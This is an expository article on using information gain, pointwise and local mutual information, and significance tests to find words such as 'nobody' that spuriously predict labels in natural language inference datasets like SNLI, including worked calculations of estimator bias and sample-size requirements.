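# Mutual information and information gain as tests for spurious links between text features and labels

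## What information gain measures and how it is computed on text

In information theory, information gain, also called mutual information, measures how much learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Researchers who build or audit text datasets use it as a screen by calculating how many bits of information a feature provides about the label. A feature is any property of a text that a program can compute, such as its length or whether it contains the word "nobody", and the label is the answer that the dataset gives for that text. If a feature that should be irrelevant provides a lot of information about the label, a model may learn the feature instead of the task.

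Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, described ID3, a program that uses information gain to choose which attribute a decision tree should test first. Researchers in text categorisation, the sorting of documents by topic, later used the measure to remove uninformative words. Yang and Pedersen (1997), in *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization*, used it to discard up to 98 per cent of the distinct terms in a collection of Reuters news stories, and accuracy improved. Dataset auditors rank words the same way, but treat the highest-ranked ones as possible sources of spurious links to the labels.

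### A label that one word gives away

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Much of the work on telltale features concerns one NLI dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed crowd workers the captions of photographs, without the photographs. For each caption, the workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became the entailed, neutral and contradicting hypotheses. About 2,500 people took part, and the training set has some 550,000 pairs, with the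 three labels in almost equal numbers.

A quick way to write many false captions is to say that nobody is there. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives the example of a premise about a boy in a large pool, with the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool". The correct label is contradiction. A classifier can reach it by comparing the two sentences, or by ignoring the premise and relying on a learned link between "nobody" and contradiction. A premise such as "An empty pool at night" would distinguish the two classifiers, because the same hypothesis follows from it and the classifier that relies on "nobody" would get the label wrong.

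SNLI offers few chances of that kind, so the shortcut improves accuracy. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67 per cent of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34 per cent for always guessing the most common label. The problem may be worse when language models replace the crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the SNLI instructions. Classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses scored between 86 and 96 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the same type of classifier on SNLI.

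Such an accuracy proves that the hypotheses leak the label, but identifying which words leak it requires a score for each feature.

### Entropy, and how far a feature lowers it

Write Y for the label of an example drawn at random, and p(y) for the probability of a particular label y. The entropy of the label is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the labels. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Three equally likely labels have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, which is the most that three labels can have. If every example had the same label, the entropy would be 0.

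Now let F be a feature. The examples that share a value f of the feature have label probabilities of their own, p(y|f), and so an entropy of their own. Averaging these entropies, with each value of the feature weighted by how often it occurs, gives the conditional entropy H(Y|F). It is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, for someone who knows the feature. Information gain is the difference:

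I(Y;F) = H(Y) − H(Y|F)

Information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty, so a single observation can still leave an observer less certain than before. Carnegie Mellon University's *Finding Informative Features* (2009), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with the weather. If it rains one day in seven, the entropy of "rain today" is 0.59 bits. Suppose that it rains on half of all cloudy days. Someone who sees clouds then faces one bit of uncertainty, 0.41 more than before. But averaged over cloudy and clear days, looking at the sky never increases the uncertainty, so the gain is never negative.

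Textbooks usually define mutual information by a formula that looks quite different:

I(Y;F) = Σ p(f,y) log₂ [ p(f,y) / (p(f) p(y)) ]

Here p(f,y) is the probability that the value f and the label y occur together, and the sum runs over all pairs of a value and a label. The two definitions agree. Writing both entropies as sums over pairs gives

H(Y) − H(Y|F) = −Σ p(f,y) log₂ p(y) + Σ p(f,y) log₂ p(y|f) = Σ p(f,y) log₂ [ p(y|f) / p(y) ]

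Multiplying the top and bottom of the last fraction by p(f) gives the fraction in the textbook formula, since p(y|f) p(f) is p(f,y).

The textbook formula is symmetric in the feature and the label, so the gain also equals H(F) − H(F|Y). It is at least 0 and cannot exceed either H(Y) or H(F), so a feature that rarely varies can only have a low gain. The gain is 0 exactly when p(f,y) = p(f) p(y) for every pair of values, meaning that the feature and label are statistically independent. Two features can each have a gain of 0 and still determine the label together, as can happen when the label depends only on whether the two features agree.

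Information gain is measured in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms and in nats when computed with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.443 bits, so the entropy of three equally frequent labels is 1.585 bits, or 1.099 nats. The choice of unit never changes a ranking, but it matters when comparing figures from two papers.

### From a text to a table of counts

Applying the formula to text first requires writing the feature as a function that returns 1 or 0. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, use functions that return 1 if a word appears anywhere in the example and 0 if it does not. More elaborate features can be written the same way. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, parse each premise together with its hypothesis, and one of their yes/no features is whether "man" in the premise is aligned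 with "woman" in the hypothesis.

The next step is to count how many examples have each combination of feature value and label. The last is to put the observed frequencies into the formula in place of the true probabilities, which gives what statisticians call the plug-in estimate. The Carnegie Mellon University notes do this for 102 newspaper stories, 57 about art and 45 about music, with the feature "contains the word *paint*". The word occurs in 12 art stories and no music stories. Without the feature, the uncertainty about the topic is 0.99 bits. For the 12 stories with "paint", it is zero. The other 90 are split evenly between art and music, so for them it is 1 bit. The weighted average is 90/102, or 0.88 bits, and subtracting this from 0.99 gives an information gain of 0.11 bits.

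Some researchers adjust the counts before calculating information gain. Friedman and colleagues, for example, add 1 to every cell of the table so that no combination has an estimated probability of zero. The adjustment has little effect on a large dataset. On a small one, the unadjusted (plug-in) estimate of information gain tends to be too high, even for a feature with no real link to the label.

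Length and other numeric features must be divided into categories before they can go in a table of counts. Quinlan, for example, describes temperature as cool, mild or hot. For SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the hypotheses with five tokens (words or punctuation marks) or fewer are entailments, and half of those with twelve or more are neutral. Three bins for hypothesis length (5 or fewer, 6 to 11, and 12 or more) would capture both tendencies. A cruder option is a single threshold, which makes length a yes/no feature. *UNMASK* (2026), a system for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, has a yes/no pattern for hypothesis length.

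Any choice of bins affects the measured gain. Splitting a bin can raise the gain or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, so finer bins always score at least as well. In the extreme case, a feature such as a serial number has a different value for every example. Its measured gain is all of H(Y), even though it is useless for predicting the labels of new text.

### The word "nobody" in SNLI

Serrano and colleagues report that 2,381 of the 549,367 SNLI training examples contain "nobody" in the premise or the hypothesis, and that 2,368 of these are labeled contradiction. They do not report an information gain, so the following calculation from their counts is new. It assumes that the three labels are equally common, which is very nearly true, and that the other 13 examples split evenly between entailment and neutral. Any other split gives the same answer to four decimal places.

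| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "nobody" | 2,368 | 13 | 2,381 |
| Does not | 180,754 | 366,232 | 546,986 |
| Total | 183,122 | 366,245 | 549,367 |

Without the feature, the uncertainty about the label is 1.585 bits. Among the examples with "nobody", 99.5 per cent are contradictions, and the entropy is only 0.054 bits. Among the rest, the share of contradictions slips from 33.3 to 33.0 per cent, and the entropy falls by a mere 0.00003 bits. The examples with the word make up 0.433 per cent of the data. So

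I(Y;F) ≈ 0.00433 × (1.585 − 0.054) + 0.99567 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.0067 bits

The information gain of "nobody" is 0.4 per cent of the 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the label. This is a poor measure of how strongly the word points to contradiction, since the odds of contradiction are 182 to 1 when it appears. The gain is small because "nobody" appears in only one example out of 231. Gain is an average over all examples, and in the other 230 the word's absence provides almost no information about the label. An equally rare word that predicted the label perfectly whenever it appeared would score 0.0069 bits, so "nobody" is close to the maximum for a word this rare.

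A weak cue can have as much information gain as a strong one if it is more common. If half of the hypotheses in each outer length bin have the favoured label and the rest split evenly between the other two labels, the entropy in those bins is 1.5 bits, a reduction of only 0.085. Length then has the same gain as "nobody" once the two outer bins together hold 8 per cent of the hypotheses. They very probably hold more, since Bowman and colleagues report a mean length of 8.3 tokens.

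Comparing gains across datasets also requires dividing each gain by the label's entropy, H(Y). In a worked example from Stanford NLP Group's *Mutual information*, a textbook page on choosing features, the word "export" has a gain of 0.00011 bits about whether a Reuters story concerns poultry, a sixtieth of the figure for "nobody". But only 190 of the 801,948 stories concern poultry, so guessing "not poultry" is nearly always right, and the label's entropy is just 0.0032 bits. "Export" removes about 3.5 per cent of that entropy, a larger share than "nobody" removes in SNLI.

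### Pointwise and local mutual information

Someone who wants to know how strongly "nobody" points to contradiction, when it does occur, needs a different number. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often one feature value and one label occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(f,y) = log₂ [ p(f,y) / (p(f) p(y)) ] = log₂ [ p(y|f) / p(y) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between "nobody" and contradiction is log₂(0.9945 / 0.3333), or 1.58 bits. The highest possible value here is 1.585 bits. PMI is the term inside the sum in the textbook formula for information gain, so information gain is the average PMI over all the cells of the table, weighted by each cell's probability.

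Without the averaging, PMI ignores how frequent a word is, and rare words rank highest. A word that occurs once in all of SNLI, in a contradiction, has a PMI of 1.585 bits and outranks "nobody". The Carnegie Mellon University notes rank words by gain and also by how far the presence of the word reduces the entropy, a score that ignores frequency just as PMI does. The list ranked by gain begins with "art", "painting" and "museum". The other list begins with "abandoned", "abc", "abroad" and "abstractions", in alphabetical order, because every word that occurs in only one of the two topics ties for first place.

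Smoothing is one remedy. Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI on SNLI. Adding 100 to a word's count with each label lowers the PMI of the word seen once from 1.585 bits to about 0.01, but lowers that of "nobody" only from 1.58 to 1.47.

Another remedy is to multiply PMI by the joint frequency, which gives local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(f,y) = p(f,y) × PMI(f,y)

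In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used this measure, which they took from the linguist Stefan Evert, to find phrases that were frequent and closely tied to one label. They applied it to FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence. The top two-word phrase for refuted claims was "did not", and 83 per cent of its occurrences were in refuted claims.

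LMI can give too much weight to frequent phrases. When Román Jaimes ranked the two-word phrases in SNLI by their LMI with contradiction, "in the" came first, although only 42 per cent of its 33,127 occurrences are in contradictions. "Nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times and always in a contradiction, came sixth. Román Jaimes fixes this by weighting by the logarithm of the joint count instead of the count itself, which moves "nobody is" to first place.

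Plain information gain would also have ranked "nobody is" higher. The table below gives all three measures, in bits, calculated from the published counts. This calculation is also new. It assumes that each occurrence of a phrase is one example and that the remaining occurrences of "in the" are split evenly between the other two labels.

| Feature | Information gain | PMI with contradiction | LMI with contradiction |
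|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 0.0067 | 1.58 | 0.0068 |
| "nobody is" | 0.0052 | 1.585 | 0.0051 |
| "in the" | 0.0015 | 0.33 | 0.0084 |
| A word seen once, in a contradiction | 0.000003 | 1.585 | 0.000003 |

LMI is only one cell of the sum that makes up information gain. "In the" has a large positive score in its cell for contradiction because the phrase is so common. But it occurs less often with the other two labels than independence predicts, so those cells are negative and cancel about five sixths of that score in the full sum. "Nobody is" has no negative cells for the other labels to offset its score.

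Older papers use "mutual information" for different quantities, so it helps to check which one an author means. Yang and Pedersen use it for PMI, which did badly in their comparison, a result they blamed on its bias towards rare terms. Their "information gain", one of the two most effective measures, is what most textbooks call mutual information. Quinlan, in a footnote, uses "mutual information" for the uncertainty remaining after the test.

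### What makes a dependence spurious

A spurious dependence, in the working sense, is a statistical link between a feature and the label that a model should not use as a substitute for the task. Stricter definitions exist but disagree with one another, and the working sense is enough for the word "nobody". Serrano and colleagues argue that knowing the word occurs somewhere in a pair of sentences gives no information about whether the first entails the second. Their argument relies on the definition of NLI rather than on counts of examples.

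Information gain is computed from p(f,y), p(f) and p(y), which are all estimated from counts. None of them records whether the link between a feature and a label belongs to the task. When Friedman and colleagues ranked features of IMDb reviews by their mutual information with the verdict, positive or negative, the most informative ones included adjectives of praise and blame, which a sentiment model ought to use. Scores such as "4/10" and the names of actors also ranked high, including Steven Seagal's, which was linked to negative reviews. If an adjective and a numerical score had the same table of counts, they would have the same gain. *FiLoRA* (2026), which ranks groups of features in film and emotional-speech datasets by mutual information, also concludes that the ranking alone does not separate the features that belong to the task from the spurious ones.

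A word's link to a label can be partly spurious and partly legitimate. "Animal" is among the words most closely tied to entailment in SNLI, because workers who needed a true caption for a picture of a dog often wrote that there was an animal. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the word appears is relying on a spurious link. But Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the examples that make the word predictive could also keep a model from learning that a dog is an animal.

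## A feature with no real link to the label, measured on a small sample

A high gain does not show that a link is spurious, and on a small sample it does not even show that a link exists. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of 200 texts and records the result as a feature. The coin has nothing to do with the labels, so its true gain is zero. But the plug-in estimate is zero only if the texts marked "heads" have exactly the same mix of labels as the whole set. If the three labels have 67, 67 and 66 texts, then 67/200 of the texts marked "heads" would need to have the first label, and that is a whole number only when there are 0 or 200 heads. The estimated gain is therefore positive whenever the tosses include both heads and tails.

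We can predict how much information an unrelated feature will seem to provide about the label in a small sample. The worked figures below are new calculations unless a source is named, and those for 200 texts assume three equally common labels.

### Where the upward bias comes from

The estimated gain is too high because estimated entropies are too low. For example, a fair coin has a true entropy of 1 bit. If it is tossed twice, the plug-in entropy is 0 when the tosses match and 1 bit when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is half a bit. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* that entropy estimates are generally too low because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so random errors in the frequencies lower it on average.

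A second-order expansion gives the size of the error. For k categories with true probabilities pᵢ and observed frequencies p̂ᵢ, in nats,

H(p̂) ≈ H(p) + (terms that average to zero) − Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / (2pᵢ)

The average squared error of an observed frequency is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, where n is the number of examples. Category i therefore lowers the estimated entropy by (1 − pᵢ)/(2n) on average, which sums to (k − 1)/(2n) over all k categories. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues trace this result to Miller in 1955 in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2015). The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back.

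Information gain combines three entropies, I(Y;F) = H(F) + H(Y) − H(F,Y), where H(F,Y) is the entropy of the pairs of feature value and label. With r feature values and s labels there are rs possible pairs. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines the three errors:

−(r−1)/(2n) − (s−1)/(2n) + (rs−1)/(2n) = (r−1)(s−1)/(2n)

Pairs of feature value and label have the most categories, so their entropy is underestimated the most in a small sample. Information gain subtracts this entropy, so the estimated gain is too high.

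For the coin, r = 2, s = 3 and n = 200, which gives a bias of 0.005 nats, or 0.0072 bits. A coin toss measured on 200 texts therefore scores higher on average than "nobody" does on all of SNLI (0.0067 bits). On a dataset of SNLI's size, the coin's bias would be less than three millionths of a bit.

The bias also inflates the gain of features that are linked to the label. In Bâ's example, a motor insurer sorts drivers into three age classes and claims into four classes of severity. The true gain is 0.0097 nats, but with 100 policyholders the bias alone is 0.03 nats. In language data, Arora and colleagues repeated a study of the association between gendered inanimate nouns and the adjectives that modify them. For Italian, the plug-in estimate was 20 per cent of the maximum possible mutual information, and a Bayesian estimator designed for sparse data lowered it to 11.4 per cent. The effect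 stayed statistically significant in five of the seven languages, so the link was real, but the published estimates were too large. Arabic and Greek, the two languages with the least data, had the highest plug-in values, as the bias would produce.

### The largest gain that chance is likely to produce

The bias is only an average, and an auditor who sorts features by gain looks at the extremes. For those, statisticians have the G statistic, which compares each observed count O in a table with the count E that independence predicts:

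G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

Since O is n p̂(f,y) and E is n p̂(f) p̂(y), each term is n times the matching term of the plug-in gain. So G is 2n times the gain in nats.

When the feature and the label are independent and the counts are large enough, G follows a chi-squared distribution with (r−1)(s−1) degrees of freedom. The distribution's mean equals its degrees of freedom, which is the bias formula multiplied by 2n. Bâ simulated 2,000 two-by-two tables at each of several sample sizes. The mean of G should be 1 for these tables, and it was 1.05 with 50 examples and 1.00 with 500.

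Bâ recommends the bias-corrected gain for testing independence, arguing that it avoids false positives. But Bâ's derivation shows that the correction lowers the statistic and its proper threshold by the same amount, so the decision never changes. The correction helps estimate how strong a link is, but it doesn't help test whether one exists.

A yes/no feature and three labels give two degrees of freedom, so the probability that an independent feature has a measured gain above t nats is e^(−nt). At n = 200, one independent feature in 20 exceeds 0.022 bits, and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.05 bits. An auditor who screens 1,000 independent noise features should therefore expect the highest gain among them to be about 0.05 bits, more than seven times the gain of "nobody".

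The same formula converts a gain into a p-value, the probability that an independent feature would score at least as high. *Logarithmic Asymptotic Relations Between p-Values and Mutual Information* (Mori and Kawamura, 2023) proves a similar relation for Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of a table from its row and column totals. For large samples, the gain is roughly −ln(p)/n. A gain of 0.0067 bits has a p-value of about 0.4 on 200 texts, but below 10^(−1,000) on SNLI. A gain is therefore hard to interpret without its sample size.

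### Testing thousands of words at once

The usual threshold of p < 0.05 passes one noise feature in 20, or 1,400 words from a vocabulary of 28,000. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 per cent. For 28,000 words, p must be below 1.8 in a million. On 200 texts, a word needs a gain of 0.095 bits to meet that threshold, 14 times the gain of "nobody".

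The Bonferroni correction's strictness makes sense if a single false alarm would do serious harm. If someone is going to read through the flagged words anyway, a few false alarms do little harm, and the auditor can instead control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/28,000, and flags the first k words. If it flags 100 words, the last of them faced a threshold 100 times looser than Bonferroni's. The procedure keeps the false-discovery rate at or below 5% when the tests are independent, and under some forms of positive dependence.

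A permutation test avoids the chi-squared formula. The auditor shuffles the labels among the texts, which destroys any link but preserves how often each word and each label occurs, and then recalculates the gain. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of the 1,001 gains, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. It can never be below 1/1,001, so 28,000 separate tests with a Bonferroni correction would need about 560,000 shuffles. A faster method is to record only the highest gain of any word in each shuffle. A word passes if its real gain exceeds 95 per cent of those maxima, and this test already accounts for the size of the vocabulary. If the features have different numbers of values, the auditor should compare p-values instead of gains, or the features with the most values will determine the threshold for all the others.

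Shuffling labels across the whole sample is valid only if the texts are interchangeable. That is not quite true of SNLI, where each caption comes with one hypothesis per label, so the shuffle should move labels only within each caption's set of three hypotheses.

Held-out replication is the simplest safeguard. The auditor picks the top features on one part of the data and measures them again on the rest. The best of 1,000 coins scores 0.05 bits on the first 200 texts, but on the next 200 it averages 0.0072 bits, like any other coin. If only ten features are retested, the Bonferroni threshold is a lenient 0.005. However, splitting the data leaves less for each stage.

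### Rare words

The chi-squared approximation needs a large enough expected count in every cell of the table. A common rule of thumb is at least 5, so with three equally common labels a word must occur at least 15 times. Most words in most collections occur less often than that. In *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (1993), Dunning warned that text researchers often relied on normal distributions without justification, even though rare events make up a large fraction of real text, and proposed likelihood-ratio tests such as G, which work on smaller samples.

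However, the chi-squared approximation for G can be inaccurate when a word is rare. Suppose a word occurs 13 times in a large dataset, always with the same label. If the word were independent of the label, the chance of this would be 3 × (1/3)^13, or 1.9 in a million. The chi-squared approximation gives 0.6 in a million. The Bonferroni threshold for 28,000 words lies between the two, so the approximation would flag a word that an exact calculation would not.

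Larger tables make the problem worse. *A Normal Test for Independence via Generalized Mutual Information* (2022) reports simulations of 11-by-11 tables, tested at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A chi-squared test with degrees of freedom based on the categories that appeared in the sample had an actual rate of 6.3 per cent with 30 examples, 3.7 per cent with 100 and 1.2 per cent with 500. The encyclopedia article *G test* quotes John McDonald's advice to use an exact test for total samples under 1,000. McDonald adds that 1,000 is not a special number, and that at that size the exact and approximate tests give almost the same answer.

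The bias formula fails for rare words too. Jiao and colleagues explain that the next term in the expansion of entropy contains the sum of 1/pᵢ, which grows without limit as categories become rarer. For an independent word as rare as "nobody", the average plug-in gain on 200 texts is about 0.005 bits, while the formula gives 0.0072. Any word that occurs in exactly one of the 200 texts scores about 0.008 bits, whatever that text's label.

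### Features with many values

The bias grows with the number of values a feature can take. An independent feature with 20 values averages 0.137 bits on 200 texts, 19 times the average for a coin flip. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) reports a test in which random forests, which are collections of decision trees, were fitted to 1,000 generated data points with outcomes unrelated to any feature. The categorical features had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, and those with more categories received higher importance scores. *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) compares a two-category feature with a three-category one, both independent of a yes/no label, using Gini gain, a close relative of information gain. On 100 data points, the three-category feature scores higher 70 per cent of the time.

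The serial number is again the extreme case, with a plug-in gain of 1.585 bits on 200 texts. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that splitting on a feature whose values are all unique memorises the labels perfectly.

Subtracting the bias does not reliably fix this. With 200 values and three labels, there are 600 possible cells. The formula gives a bias of 199 × 2/400 = 0.995 nats, or 1.435 bits, which leaves a gain of about 0.15 bits for a feature that provides no information about the label. But only 200 of those cells contain a text, and software that corrects each entropy separately often counts only the occupied ones. The feature and the feature-label pairs then have 200 categories each, so their corrections cancel. Only the small upward correction to the label entropy remains, and it raises the corrected gain to 1.592 bits, which is more than the uncorrected label entropy.

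*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares corrections on a feature of this kind. A network built from ReLU units divides its possible inputs into regions, and the feature is the region into which an input falls. In a wide network, nearly every example has a region to itself. Occupancy is the number of occupied regions per example. Below an occupancy of 0.05, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. Above 0.9, it lowered the average estimate to −2.46 bits, an impossible value that reveals the failure. The other three corrections, including two designed for sparse data, gave estimates that look plausible, within 0.07 bits of the label entropy, because of the same cancellation that occurs with the serial number.

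Repeating the measurement would not have exposed the error. The plug-in estimate varied by 0.148 bits between training runs when occupancy was low, but by only 0.002 bits when occupancy was above 0.9, where the error was largest. The paper recommends reporting the occupancy and the share of regions that hold a single example. An auditor can do the same for any text feature by counting its distinct values and the values that occur only once.

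Smoothing the counts does not fix this problem either. Jiao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the plug-in estimate of entropy needs many more examples than there are categories, even with the Miller–Madow correction or a constant added to every count. The best known estimators reduce the number of examples needed only by a logarithmic factor.

### Ranking features fairly

Quinlan's remedy for many-valued attributes was the gain ratio, which divides the gain by the feature's own entropy. A serial number on 200 texts has an entropy of 7.64 bits, which reduces its score to 0.21, but this is still higher than the ratio of 0.17 for "nobody" on SNLI. The ratio is also inflated for features whose own entropy is close to zero, so Quinlan applied it only to attributes with at least average gain. A more fundamental problem is that the ratio does not account for sample size, so it cannot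 distinguish a real link from an accidental one.

Adjusted mutual information does make that allowance. Romano and colleagues describe the general form:

adjusted score = (measured − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between annotators, has the same form. The expected value is the average over all ways of shuffling the labels. A serial number has the same gain, 1.585 bits, under every shuffle, so the numerator and the score are both zero.

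The adjustment is also useful for choosing bins, since splitting a bin never lowers the plug-in gain. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that uses adjusted mutual information as the tiebreaker between a fine set of categories and a merged version of it, because the uncorrected bias always favours the finer set.

A score that averages zero for noise can still rank noise features unfairly. Steck (2012) points out in *Ranking by Dependence* that the gain of an independent feature has a standard deviation of √(d/2)/n nats for d degrees of freedom. After the bias correction, noise features with 2 and 20 values both average zero, but the standard deviation is more than four times as large for the one with 20. A list of the highest corrected gains will therefore fill up with many-valued noise. In one of Steck's simulations,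 features with two values were slightly more informative than features with four, yet on small samples the bias-corrected gain favoured the features with four.

Dividing by the standard deviation solves this for noise and creates the opposite problem for real links. Two features with the same true gain would get different scores, and the one with fewer values would win. Steck proposes a compromise called standardized information:

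SI = √(2n × gain in nats) − √d

Near zero, it behaves like a score measured in standard deviations. For strong links, the first term dominates and the number of values has little effect. The table compares the scores of an uninformative feature and an informative one. Adjusted mutual information here uses the mean of the two entropies as its maximum.

| Score | Serial number, 200 texts | "nobody", all of SNLI |
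|---|---|---|
| Plug-in gain (bits) | 1.585 | 0.0067 |
| Corrected, all possible cells (bits) | 0.15 | 0.0067 |
| Corrected, occupied cells only (bits) | 1.592 | 0.0067 |
| Gain ratio | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0 | 0.008 |
| Standardized information | 1.0 | 70 |

Only the last two rank the features correctly. A coin flip used as a feature reaches a standardized information of about 1.0 one time in 20.

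Romano and colleagues doubt that any score can be fair in every case. P-values and standardized scores treat features equally when none is linked to the label, but when the links are real, they favour features with fewer categories or more data. Romano and colleagues instead subtract the gain that noise would exceed with a chosen probability, and tune that probability on held-out data. For an audit, it is probably best to use both a p-value to decide whether a link exists and a corrected gain to describe its size.

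### Large values that no sample can certify

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method whose lower bound on mutual information is correct at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the true probabilities are. Given N examples, where N is at least 50, the bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96 per cent of the time.

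Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so the proof treats any lower bound on mutual information as a lower bound on entropy too. It starts with a variable that has an enormous number of rare values and replaces those values with a pool of equally likely ones whose size is a fixed multiple of N². As in the birthday problem, a sample of N will rarely contain the same rare value twice in either case, so samples from the two variables look alike. The entropy of the replacement is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method whose lower bound must hold for the replacement therefore cannot return a bound larger than that for the original.

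The limit does not affect a screen for telltale words, because three labels have at most 1.1 nats of entropy and the limit for 200 texts is 15.6 nats. It matters when both variables have high entropy, such as a prompt and a long response. Certifying 100 bits of mutual information would take about 90 trillion examples. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) goes beyond guaranteed bounds to estimates, and concludes that any estimator that assumes nothing about the distribution needs a number of examples exponential in the mutual information.

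### Real cues that a small sample misses

Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real cues. A test's power is the probability that it detects a link that exists. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) uses power as the standard for comparing tests, and notes that the method with the tightest bound on mutual information may not have the most power.

"Nobody" appears in one SNLI example in 231, so a random sample of 200 has a 42 per cent chance of not containing it, in which case its measured gain is zero. If it occurs once, its measured gain is the same as that of every other word that occurs once.

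If a word is independent of three equally common labels, the chance that all k of its occurrences share one label is 3 × (1/3)^k. This falls below the Bonferroni threshold for 28,000 words when k reaches 14. "Nobody" appears on average about 14 times in 3,200 examples, so a sample of that size has only an even chance of containing enough occurrences. For an 80 per cent chance, the auditor needs about 4,000 examples. Someone who suspected "nobody" in advance and tested no other word would need only four occurrences, or some 900 examples, so it helps to write down likely cues before looking at the data.

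For a common feature, the chi-squared distribution gives the required sample size more directly. A real link increases G on average by 2n times the true gain in nats, where n is the number of examples. *Uncovering shared common genetic risk factors for various aspects of complex disorders* (2009) describes the method for genetic studies, which is to divide the total increase the test requires by the increase each observation contributes. With one degree of freedom and a threshold of p < 0.01, the total for 80 per cent power is 11.68. A common yes/no feature with a yes/no label and a gain of 0.0067 bits would therefore need roughly 1,300 examples, and one with a tenth of that gain would need ten times as many.

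Any test needs more examples when the variables can take many more values. *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) cites a lower bound, due to Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, on the number of examples any test needs to distinguish a mutual information of zero from one of at least ε. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to 1/ε and to the three-quarter power of the number of values of one variable. If that variable has sixteen times as many values, the bound is eight times as high.

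An audit that flags nothing should therefore state the smallest gain it could have detected. For yes/no features on 200 texts, with a correction for testing 28,000 words, the smallest detectable gain is about 0.1 bits. The word "nobody" would need to be about 14 times as common to reach it.

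## Screening SNLI and other datasets for words and phrases that give away the label

SNLI is so large that sampling error can't explain the information gain for "nobody". In 2018, two groups of researchers independently audited the dataset. Both trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone to measure how well they predicted the label, then scored individual words to find which ones made that prediction possible.

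### The 2018 audits

Gururangan and colleagues reached 67 per cent on SNLI with fastText, a classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. The same classifier scored about 53 per cent on MNLI, a later dataset whose premises come from many genres, including fiction, letters and telephone calls. Always guessing the most common label scores about 35 per cent on MNLI.

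Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone from ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them and reached 69 per cent accuracy on SNLI. The largest relative improvements were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.

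The accuracy of a classifier that sees only the hypotheses also sets a minimum on how much information they carry about the label. By Fano's inequality, a classifier with three labels and an error rate of e leaves at most h(e) + e bits of uncertainty, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. An error rate of 33 per cent leaves at most 1.245 bits, so an SNLI hypothesis provides at least 1.585 − 1.245 = 0.34 bits about the label. By this new calculation, the hypotheses leak at least 50 times as much information as "nobody" does, so most of the leak must come from other cues.

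Gururangan and colleagues looked for those cues by ranking words by their smoothed PMI with each label. In SNLI, the top words for entailment included "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal", which are general enough to be true of many pictures. Those for neutral included "tall", "sad" and "favorite", which add details that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. Those for contradiction included "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat". "Sleeping" contradicts captions that describe someone doing something else, and "cat" contradicts captions about dogs, which appear in many of the photographs.

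The workers' instructions may have suggested some of these habits. For a picture of two dogs running through a field, they gave "There are animals outdoors" as the example of a true caption. In the example of a caption that might be true, puppies were running "to catch a stick". Purpose clauses like this one are typical of neutral hypotheses throughout the dataset.

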